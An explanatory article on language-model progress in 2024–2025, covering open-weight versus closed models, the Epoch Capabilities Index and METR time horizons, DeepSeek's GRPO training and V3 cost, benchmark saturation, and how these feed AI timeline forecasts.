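# Progress in open-weight and frontier language models in 2024–2025, and what it did to AI forecasts

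## Open weights, closed models and how progress is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text or code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek build them. In 2024 and 2025, the best models improved faster than before on most indices that track them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, stayed within months of the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Some forecasters concluded that very capable AI would arrive sooner than they had thought, while others found the gains narrow or too expensive to sustain. Much of this disagreement is about what the measurements mean.

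### Weights and who holds them

A model's weights, or parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions are good. They hold whatever the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data, at a small cost. They can remove the developer's safeguards too, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that well-meaning users can weaken those safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for something else. The developer cannot recall a release, because copies circulate indefinitely.

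An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model is available only through its developer's app or programming interface, so the developer can monitor its use, change the model, or withdraw it. For example, researchers at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, wanted to include OpenAI's early model GPT-3 in a long comparison, but OpenAI no longer offered the original. Kwa, West and colleagues used the closest substitute still available in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

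"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though companies often use it for the same releases. In science and software, it means that the code, data and methods are public, so that others can rebuild and improve the work. The Open Source Initiative, which publishes a standard definition of open-source software, has written a definition for AI with the same requirement. Many "open" models don't meet it because their developers withhold the training data or the full code. Users can run and modify these models but can't recreate them from scratch. Licences may also have limited effect on how models are used. Meta's licence forbade using its open-weight models for military purposes, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that Chinese military users did so anyway.

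Open-weight models also vary widely in size. In mid-2025, among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing them, some were about 400 times the size of others. Comparisons with closed models concern only the top of that range. The frontier is the best score that any publicly known model has reached by a given date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore counts a model as a frontier model if, on release, it scores higher than every earlier model. An open-weight model could in principle qualify, but this definition excludes any model that a company uses only in-house and keeps secret.

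### Why single benchmarks fill up

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its scores separate models only within a limited range of ability, because all models below that range get about the lowest achievable score and all models above it get about the highest. The lowest can be 0%, but guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, and errors in the answer key can put the highest below 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, explains that models improve so quickly that they spend little time within this range. A chart of one benchmark therefore shows a flat stretch, a steep climb and another flat stretch. The second flat stretch would appear however fast the models kept improving, even though it looks like stalled progress.

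Replacing a full benchmark with a harder one restores the separation and breaks the series. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to join the pieces. It rests on an idea from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model *m* gets one number for its ability, θ. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, b, and a slope, a. The expected score of the model on the benchmark is then

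P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the term in brackets is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how sharply the score rises around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives fitted values for two benchmarks that happen to share a difficulty of 145.4. One is WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code (slope 0.08). The other is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles (slope 0.21). Take one model with ability 140 and another with 150. For the weaker model on WeirdML, a(θ − b) is 0.08 × (140 − 145.4), or −0.43, and σ(−0.43) is 39%. The other entries come out the same way:

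| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model with ability 150 | 59% | 72% |

So the same ten-point difference in ability produces a gap of 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other. If the weaker model had taken only WeirdML and the stronger one only ARC-AGI, their scores of 39% and 72% could not be compared directly. But we can use each benchmark's curve to convert the scores into abilities of about 140 and 150, which can be compared.

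Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the abilities, choosing the values that best reproduce a large, incomplete table of scores. This works because enough models have been scored on several of the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are well clear of the floor and the ceiling. The fit does not use release dates or computing power, so the formula does not build in any rise in ability over time.

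The formula determines only the differences between models' abilities, so the scale needs two anchors. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A single benchmark can distinguish models well over only a limited part of this scale. A model's expected ARC-AGI score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points, less than the gap between the two anchors.

One additional ECI point raises a model's odds of success on every benchmark by a fixed factor that depends on the benchmark's slope. Near the middle of the curve, one point adds about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML. ECI points are not percentages, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.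 Scores also move slightly between editions because each new result changes the whole fit.

The ECI's boldest assumption is that one number can represent a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't, but show that it works fairly well as an approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values account for about 81% of the variation. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A specialised model can therefore excel in its own field and still get a low ECI. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so "general capability" here means capability across the tests that people have chosen to write.

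### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses almost the same curve as the ECI. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, whereas the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models perform on it.

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script, take seconds. A mid-length task, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. One of the longest, rewriting a trading program to run about 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience were timed on most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The AI tries each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or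 a fail. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of these have no valid human timing and use an expert's estimate instead.

The last step is to fit the probability of success to the logarithm of task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the length of the task, while h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

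80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), where 1/4 is the ratio of failures to successes at 80% and β is the steepness of the curve. With β at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter for models from 2025 and earlier. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Figures in the same note imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which is ten times shorter and corresponds to a β of roughly 0.6.

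The 80% time horizon would be shorter than the 50% horizon even if an agent had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then have a half-life, a possibility that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers, and would fall to 80% in about a third of the time it takes to fall to 50%. The measured curves are flatter than that, which widens the gap. This is very likely because the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Overall success reaches 80% only at shorter lengths, where there are few tasks that the model always fails.

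The fitting method also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Models occasionally fail very short tasks, and those failures flatten the fitted logistic curve. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The tenfold difference is therefore partly an artefact, though the 80% horizon is clearly still several times shorter.

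A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours; the AI usually finishes them much sooner. The measure also doesn't cover all two-hour work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people timed on them had no prior familiarity with them, more like a new contractor than an employee who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on a small set of METR's own coding jobs. The AI's results were roughly what one would expect from the contractors' times.

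Individual estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval often spans a factor of two in either direction, and when METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from twelve hours to just over seven. No task in that suite exceeds 30 hours, and METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and some open-ended ones, including one that METR's own researchers marked.

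Charts of time horizons can mislead because they use a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase looks the same size. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from how AI models performed on them, and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

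### Lag and score gap

Claims about how far open-weight models are behind tend to mix two quantities, the score gap and the lag. The score gap is the difference in ability, measured in ECI points, between the best closed model and the best open-weight model released by a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it. On a chart of the best scores over time, the score gap is the vertical distance between the closed and open-weight lines, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

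If open-weight and frontier scores rise along straight, parallel lines, the lag is the gap in scores divided by the yearly rise. A gap of 5 points is a lag of six months when the frontier rises 10 points a year, and three months when it rises 20. Ho and colleagues make this conversion for rival companies. The ten best models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's own scale, or a few months at the yearly rise they estimate. If progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, the gap widens. One person can then correctly say that open-weight models are falling behind in points, and another that they are keeping pace in time.

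Neither quantity is easy to observe. The lag behind a new closed model is unknown until an open-weight model matches it. Until then, the time since the closed model's release is only a lower bound. The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. On the ARC-AGI curve, models with ability scores of 140 and 150 are 47 percentage points apart, while models at 170 and 180 are only about half a percentage point apart, although the difference in ability is the same. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

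### What a timeline is a forecast of

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some defined level. It is usually a probability distribution over dates, for example 10% by 2028, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2100, with the remainder for later or never. People normally quote the median, here 2036, but two forecasters with the same median can still disagree sharply about the next three years.

The most familiar milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, though forecasters use very different tests for it. Other milestones are narrower. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asks about an "automated coder", an AI that can take over the coding work of an AI company. Kwa and colleagues ask when the 50% horizon will pass one month, which they count as 167 working hours.

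The forecast date for that last milestone depends on how it is defined. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon doubles every six months. If the milestone requires 80% success instead of 50%, and the 80% horizon is five times shorter, reaching it takes 2.3 more doublings, or about 14 months. If the threshold stays at 50% but the task is a month of work for the project's regular maintainer, the date is 14 to 25 months later, assuming the factor of 5 to 18 from METR's coding jobs carries over to longer work. Making both changes moves the date back by two to three years, even if forecasters agree on how fast AI is improving.

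The forecast date moves later still if AI must handle many kinds of work. METR expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and at the same assumed pace, each factor of ten adds another 20 months. If the milestone requires AI to have taken over the work, not just to be capable of it, the forecast must also include the time firms need to adopt AI, which a time horizon does not measure.

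## What the laboratories released in 2024 and 2025

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 was nine months old and still had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 126.0. The highest score rose four points in the first half of 2024 and nearly 13 in the second half, when OpenAI began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. By the end of 2025 it had reached 154.2, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

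The table lists the main releases. Scores change between editions of the index, so all the scores here come from one edition of Epoch AI's data, which runs to 28 May 2026. "Open, limits" marks an open-weight model whose licence restricts some uses.

| Laboratory | Model | Released | Access | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | closed | 128.9 |
| | o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | closed | 136.0 |
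| | o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | closed | 142.8 |
| | GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | closed | 137.7 |
| | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | closed | 147.3 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 5 Aug 2025 | open | 140.8 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | closed | 150.0 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | closed | 149.7 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | closed | 153.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 Feb 2024 | closed | 127.8 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro (updated) | 24 Sep 2024 | closed | 132.8 |
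| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 Dec 2024 | closed | 135.3 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | closed | 145.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | closed | 153.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | closed | 127.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | closed | 130.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 22 Oct 2024 | closed | 134.4 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | closed | 142.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | closed | 143.4 |
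| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | closed | 147.2 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | closed | 149.9 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 9 Apr 2025 | closed | 139.2 |
| | Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | closed | 147.4 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 23 Jul 2024 | open, limits | 129.1 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 5 Apr 2025 | open, limits | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | open, limits | 133.1 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | open | 139.9 |
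| | DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | 28 May 2025 | open | 142.2 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | open | 146.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | open | 129.4 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 29 Apr 2025 | open | 139.7 |
| | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | open | 145.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 12 Jul 2025 | open, limits | 140.6 |
| | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | open, limits | 145.6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | Aug 2025 | open | no score |
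| | GLM-4.6 | 30 Sep 2025 | open | 141.4 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 22 Dec 2025 | open | 144.6 |

Models within a point or two of each other are close to tied. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.1 runs from 147.0 to 156.5, so its score of 149.7 does not show that it is worse than GPT-5. The dates refer to the model versions in the data and can be later than the announcement. Grok 3, for example, first appeared in February 2025.

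OpenAI's GPT-4o was the same kind of model as GPT-4 and scored three points higher. OpenAI then released the reasoning models o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. o1 scored 142.8, more than seven points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had released six days earlier. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all released their own reasoning models. OpenAI released o3 in April, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 in December.

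Google led briefly in early 2024 and spent most of the following year behind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released seven weeks after Gemini 2.0 Pro, scored nine points higher and took first place on the index. Three weeks later o3 overtook it. Gemini 3 Pro regained first place in November 2025 and held it for 23 days, until GPT-5.2 passed it by a margin too small to mean much.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ECI from June to September 2024, and no later Claude model led it in 2024 or 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached GPT-5's level about three and a half months after GPT-5 came out. The ECI may understate the ability of Anthropic's models, since they do better on a coding benchmark than their ECI scores predict. xAI, Elon Musk's company, began later and caught up quickly. Grok 4, released less than three months after o3, scored about the same.

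Meta took the lead among open-weight developers in July 2024 with Llama 3.1-405B, which scored within a point of the frontier. Two months later, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B matched it with about a fifth of the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. DeepSeek-V3 passed both in December, and DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks later. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's releases attracted wide popular attention because they reportedly came close to the best models at a small fraction of the cost.

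From the summer of 2025, the leading open-weight models were mostly Chinese. By the end of the year, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) each had one that scored between 144.6 and 146.5. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored nine points lower than GPT-5, which came out two days later. Alibaba also kept a larger model, Qwen3-Max, closed, but it scored 144.9, no higher than the open-weight Qwen3 from July.

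### Longer reasoning at answer time

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. If it has to answer a hard problem immediately, it can do very little computation first. Writing out intermediate steps allows more computation, lets each step build on earlier results, and gives the model a chance to catch an error and try another approach. Users had already got earlier models to do this by asking for step-by-step answers. OpenAI trained o1 to do it by default and at length, which makes it a reasoning model.

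Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives some idea of what the extra writing is worth, because developers can limit how many tokens of reasoning it produces before the answer. In October 2025 Epoch AI scored these settings separately. The figures come from an earlier edition than the main table and run a few points lower:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | ECI, October 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| none | 136.2 |
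| up to 16,000 | 138.2 |
| up to 32,000 | 139.0 |
| up to 64,000 | 139.1 |

The first 16,000 reasoning tokens added two points. Raising the limit to 32,000 added another 0.8, and raising it to 64,000 added almost nothing. The effect of more reasoning varies among other models. GPT-5 scored 148.5 at its high setting and 150.0 at its medium one. The difference is probably noise, but the scores are little evidence that more reasoning always helps.

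In the same edition, Anthropic's previous model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 133.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.6 points higher without any reasoning tokens, and its longest reasoning setting added another three points. The first gain may also be partly due to reasoning training, because that training changes the same weights the model uses to answer immediately.

In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B that have the same size and, Epoch AI estimates, the same training compute. The version that reasons before answering scores 145.8, which is 6.7 points higher than the 139.1 scored by the version that answers directly. That gap is more than twice what Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained from its longest setting. However, Alibaba trained each version for its own way of answering, so the gap includes the effect of that training as well as the longer answers.

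### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI did not publish the details of o1's training, but DeepSeek published its own method, which is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A task is checkable if a program can score the attempts, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running the model's code.

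*DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) introduced DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), nearly a year before R1. "Policy" is the usual term for the model in training.

Suppose the model gets a mathematics problem with a known answer. It writes a group of answers, say eight, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A checking program then gives a reward of 1 to each answer that reaches the right result and 0 to the others. The next step is to compare every answer with its own group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the comparison as

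A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where R is an answer's reward and A is its "advantage". A positive advantage makes the tokens of that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

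| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

In the top and bottom rows, where every answer is wrong or every answer is right, no answer is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO can therefore only build on a base model that sometimes succeeds. It also needs harder problems as training goes on, because the model stops learning from the ones it always solves.

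The advantage applies to every token in the answer. If a correct answer includes mistaken steps, training reinforces them along with everything else. It separates useful habits from useless ones only over many problems.

Two safeguards limit each update. The algorithm divides each token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated the answer. If the probability of a token in a right answer rises from 0.30 to 0.36, the ratio is 1.2. Once the ratio passes a set limit, clipping removes any benefit from pushing it further, so one lucky answer can't change the model drastically. The other safeguard is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), this copy is typically the base model or a version with some fine-tuning.

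GRPO is mostly based on an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO scores an answer against a prediction of how well the model was likely to do, which requires training another network. According to the review, this network is hard to train for language models because usually only the last token of an answer earns a reward. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average. This leaves two sets of model weights in memory rather than three, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), though GRPO often needs far more sample answers per problem than other methods.

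According to the same book, the advantage calculation has biases that involve trade-offs. In the table, for example, a right answer gets +2.65 when it is the only success in its group, but +1.00 when the group is evenly split. Without the division by the standard deviation, the figures would be 0.875 and 0.5. The division gives extra weight to answers that are rare in their group, and with only eight samples a rare success may just be luck.

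DeepSeek first applied GRPO in an experiment called R1-Zero. It started from the base version of V3, which had learned to predict text but had no further training. DeepSeek skipped the usual next step, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples of good answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes the only two rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself.

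*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero developed strong reasoning abilities. However, its text was hard to read, and it mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese, within an answer. Both faults make sense given the rewards, because a muddled solution in two languages earned as much as a clear one if the result was right and the format correct.

To turn the experiment into a usable product, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

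1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. More fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples. These combined the best of the model's own answers with material unrelated to reasoning, such as writing.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, now with a second neural network that estimates which answers people would prefer.

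The last stage covers qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek introduced the learned judge only at the end because, according to the survey, reasoning skills are fragile early in training and simple rules are a safer way to build them.

R1 scored 139.9 on the ECI, 6.7 points above V3. Epoch AI estimates that total training compute rose only about 6%, from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. But R1 also has to write much longer answers, which makes it more expensive to run. Some of the improvement didn't depend on long answers. In March 2025 DeepSeek updated V3, which answers directly, and the new version scored 137.2.

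### What the $5.6 million paid for

The best-known number from the period is the cost of V3, about $5.6 million. It comes from a short calculation in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours that its graphics processors (GPUs) spent on the training run and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
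| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The GPUs were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export controls. Pre-training on 2,048 of them took a little under two months.

The number of hours is plausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, so it activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token. For 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. Llama 3.1-405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token, took more than 11 times as many operations and scored four points lower.

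*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* checked DeepSeek's reported training cost using general formulas. The formulas predicted 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported 2.8 million, so DeepSeek's design was efficient but still consistent with the known relationships between model size, data and compute. They gave a cost of only $2.9 million, mostly because they use a lower price for computing. The GPU hours are more reliable than the dollar figure because the dollar figure depends heavily on the assumed price.

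The $5.6 million covers only one successful training run. It excludes the earlier experiments and failed attempts that settled the design, staff salaries, and the cost of collecting and cleaning the data and of running the model for users. It also excludes R1's reinforcement learning, which came later, so it is not the price of R1, although people often quote it that way.

The reported cost of training DeepSeek's V3 is based on the price of renting the hardware, not buying it. If an H800 costs $30,000, a round number for illustration, the 2,048 that DeepSeek used would cost about $61 million. The rental price spreads that cost over years of use, and the V3 figure covers less than two months. This is a reasonable way to price one run, and laboratories could use it to compare their runs. But it is misleading to compare the result with another company's total spending on research, staff and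 data centres.

### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4

Some large releases scored lower than models already available. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the clearest case. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, about 18 times as many as for GPT-4 and more than 100 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1. It scored 137.7, two points below R1 and five below OpenAI's o1, which was two months older. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April, scored almost the same as GPT-4.5.

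Scaling up still improved models. GPT-4.5 scored eight points more than the latest GPT-4o and was the best non-reasoning model up to that time. But reasoning had become a way to gain as much or more with much less compute. Epoch AI's rough guess is that GPT-5 took about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute, and GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. xAI appears to have used even more compute for Grok 4 than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and Grok 4 was near the top when it came out, so large training runs and reasoning evidently work well together.

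Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is easier to defend on technical grounds than its reputation suggests. It scored four points higher than Llama 3.1-405B with about a seventeenth of the compute. But DeepSeek's V3 had reached the same score more than three months earlier, and Llama 4 included no reasoning model to compete with DeepSeek's R1. Llama 4 was 12 points behind the frontier on release, compared with one point for Llama 3.1. Meta's next flagship in Epoch AI's data, Muse Spark, is a closed model that came out a year later with a competitive score of 155.1.

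### How long a hard test stayed hard

All this progress used up benchmarks quickly. The ECI's fitted curves show how quickly on the two tests from the worked example above, ARC-AGI and WeirdML. The figures below are expected scores, and real results scatter around them:

| Model | Released | Expected on ARC-AGI | Expected on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3% | 21% |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 37% | 45% |
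| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 95% | 75% |

A test is most useful while the best models score between about 20% and 80%. On ARC-AGI, this range corresponds to ECI scores of 139 to 152. The first model to exceed 139 was o1, in December 2024, and the first to exceed 152 was Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. ARC-AGI, on which the best models had scored close to zero in mid-2024, was therefore most useful for only 11 months.

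WeirdML has remained useful for longer than ARC-AGI because its scores rise much more slowly as models improve. GPT-4o was the first frontier model to reach WeirdML's useful range, in May 2024. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. A model at that level has an expected score of 97% on ARC-AGI and 80% on WeirdML, so WeirdML was also close to the end of its useful range, after more than two years.

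The general relationship follows from the formula for the curve. A score of 20% lies ln 4 / a points below the benchmark's difficulty, where a is the slope, and a score of 80% lies the same distance above it. If the frontier rises by v points a year, then

useful life in years = 2 ln 4 / (a × v), or about 2.8 / (a × v).

Epoch AI estimates that v, the rate of progress, is 14 points a year for reasoning models and was 6 for the non-reasoning models before them. A test as steep as ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, would stay useful for 11 months at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower one. Benchmark designers can make a test last longer by mixing easy and very hard problems, which flattens the curve, or by making the whole test much too hard for current frontier models.

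Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that the formula doesn't capture. Good benchmarks and good training tasks both need an automatic way to mark answers. Once a kind of problem is easy to mark, a laboratory can generate thousands like it and train on them. The methods of 2024 and 2025 were therefore likely to bring the fastest gains on the tests that researchers find most convenient.

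## The case that progress sped up and timelines should shorten

The best-known defenders of shorter timelines work at the AI Futures Project, Anthropic and OpenAI. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, has set out much of the evidence for their view, along with his own doubts. Their arguments differ in detail but mostly share five premises:

1. Progress became faster in 2024.
2. The faster trend is a better guide to the next few years than the older, slower one.
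3. The length of the tasks an AI can complete tracks how much useful work it can do on its own.
4. At some task length, AI can take over most of the work of AI research.
5. As AI takes over that work, progress speeds up further.

The first four premises are enough to predict when research will be automated, and the fifth explains why that date matters so much. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

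### Why the recent trend might be the one to follow

Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four metrics and found strong evidence of it in three of them: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted these three metrics best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

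Critics dispute how far this extends beyond mathematics and code. But if the break is real, a forecaster who averages over the whole period since 2019 is mixing two different trends. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. They did so because METR's new task suite showed a faster trend than the old one, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had all kept to the fast pace.

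Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest point on it. In Fox's view, it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. At one doubling every three months, the difference amounts to about five weeks of progress. The advice is sound, but it also means that a forecaster who misjudges the slope will get nearly the whole forecast wrong.

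One can accept that progress sped up without expecting the faster pace to last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same data, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If so, at least one of three things must happen: AI maxes out METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without reaching AGI, the fast pace ends in 2026 or 2027, or AGI arrives in the late 2020s. The essay considers a slowdown more likely, mainly because laboratories can't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly, but it still treats the current pace as a reason for short timelines.

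### The extrapolation

The usual calculation needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time. In METR's table of January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. Anthropic released it on 24 November 2025. If the target is one working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, then

number of doublings = log₂(10,020 / 320) ≈ 5.0.

Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the days to add to the release date. The table also gives the result for 80% success, assuming the 80% horizon grows at the same rate. That column starts from 27 minutes, the 80% horizon that The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives for the same model on METR's older task suite. A one-month horizon is 8.5 doublings above that.

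| Doubling time | Basis | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | close to METR's original estimate of seven months | September 2028 | September 2030 |
| 131 days | trend since 2023 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
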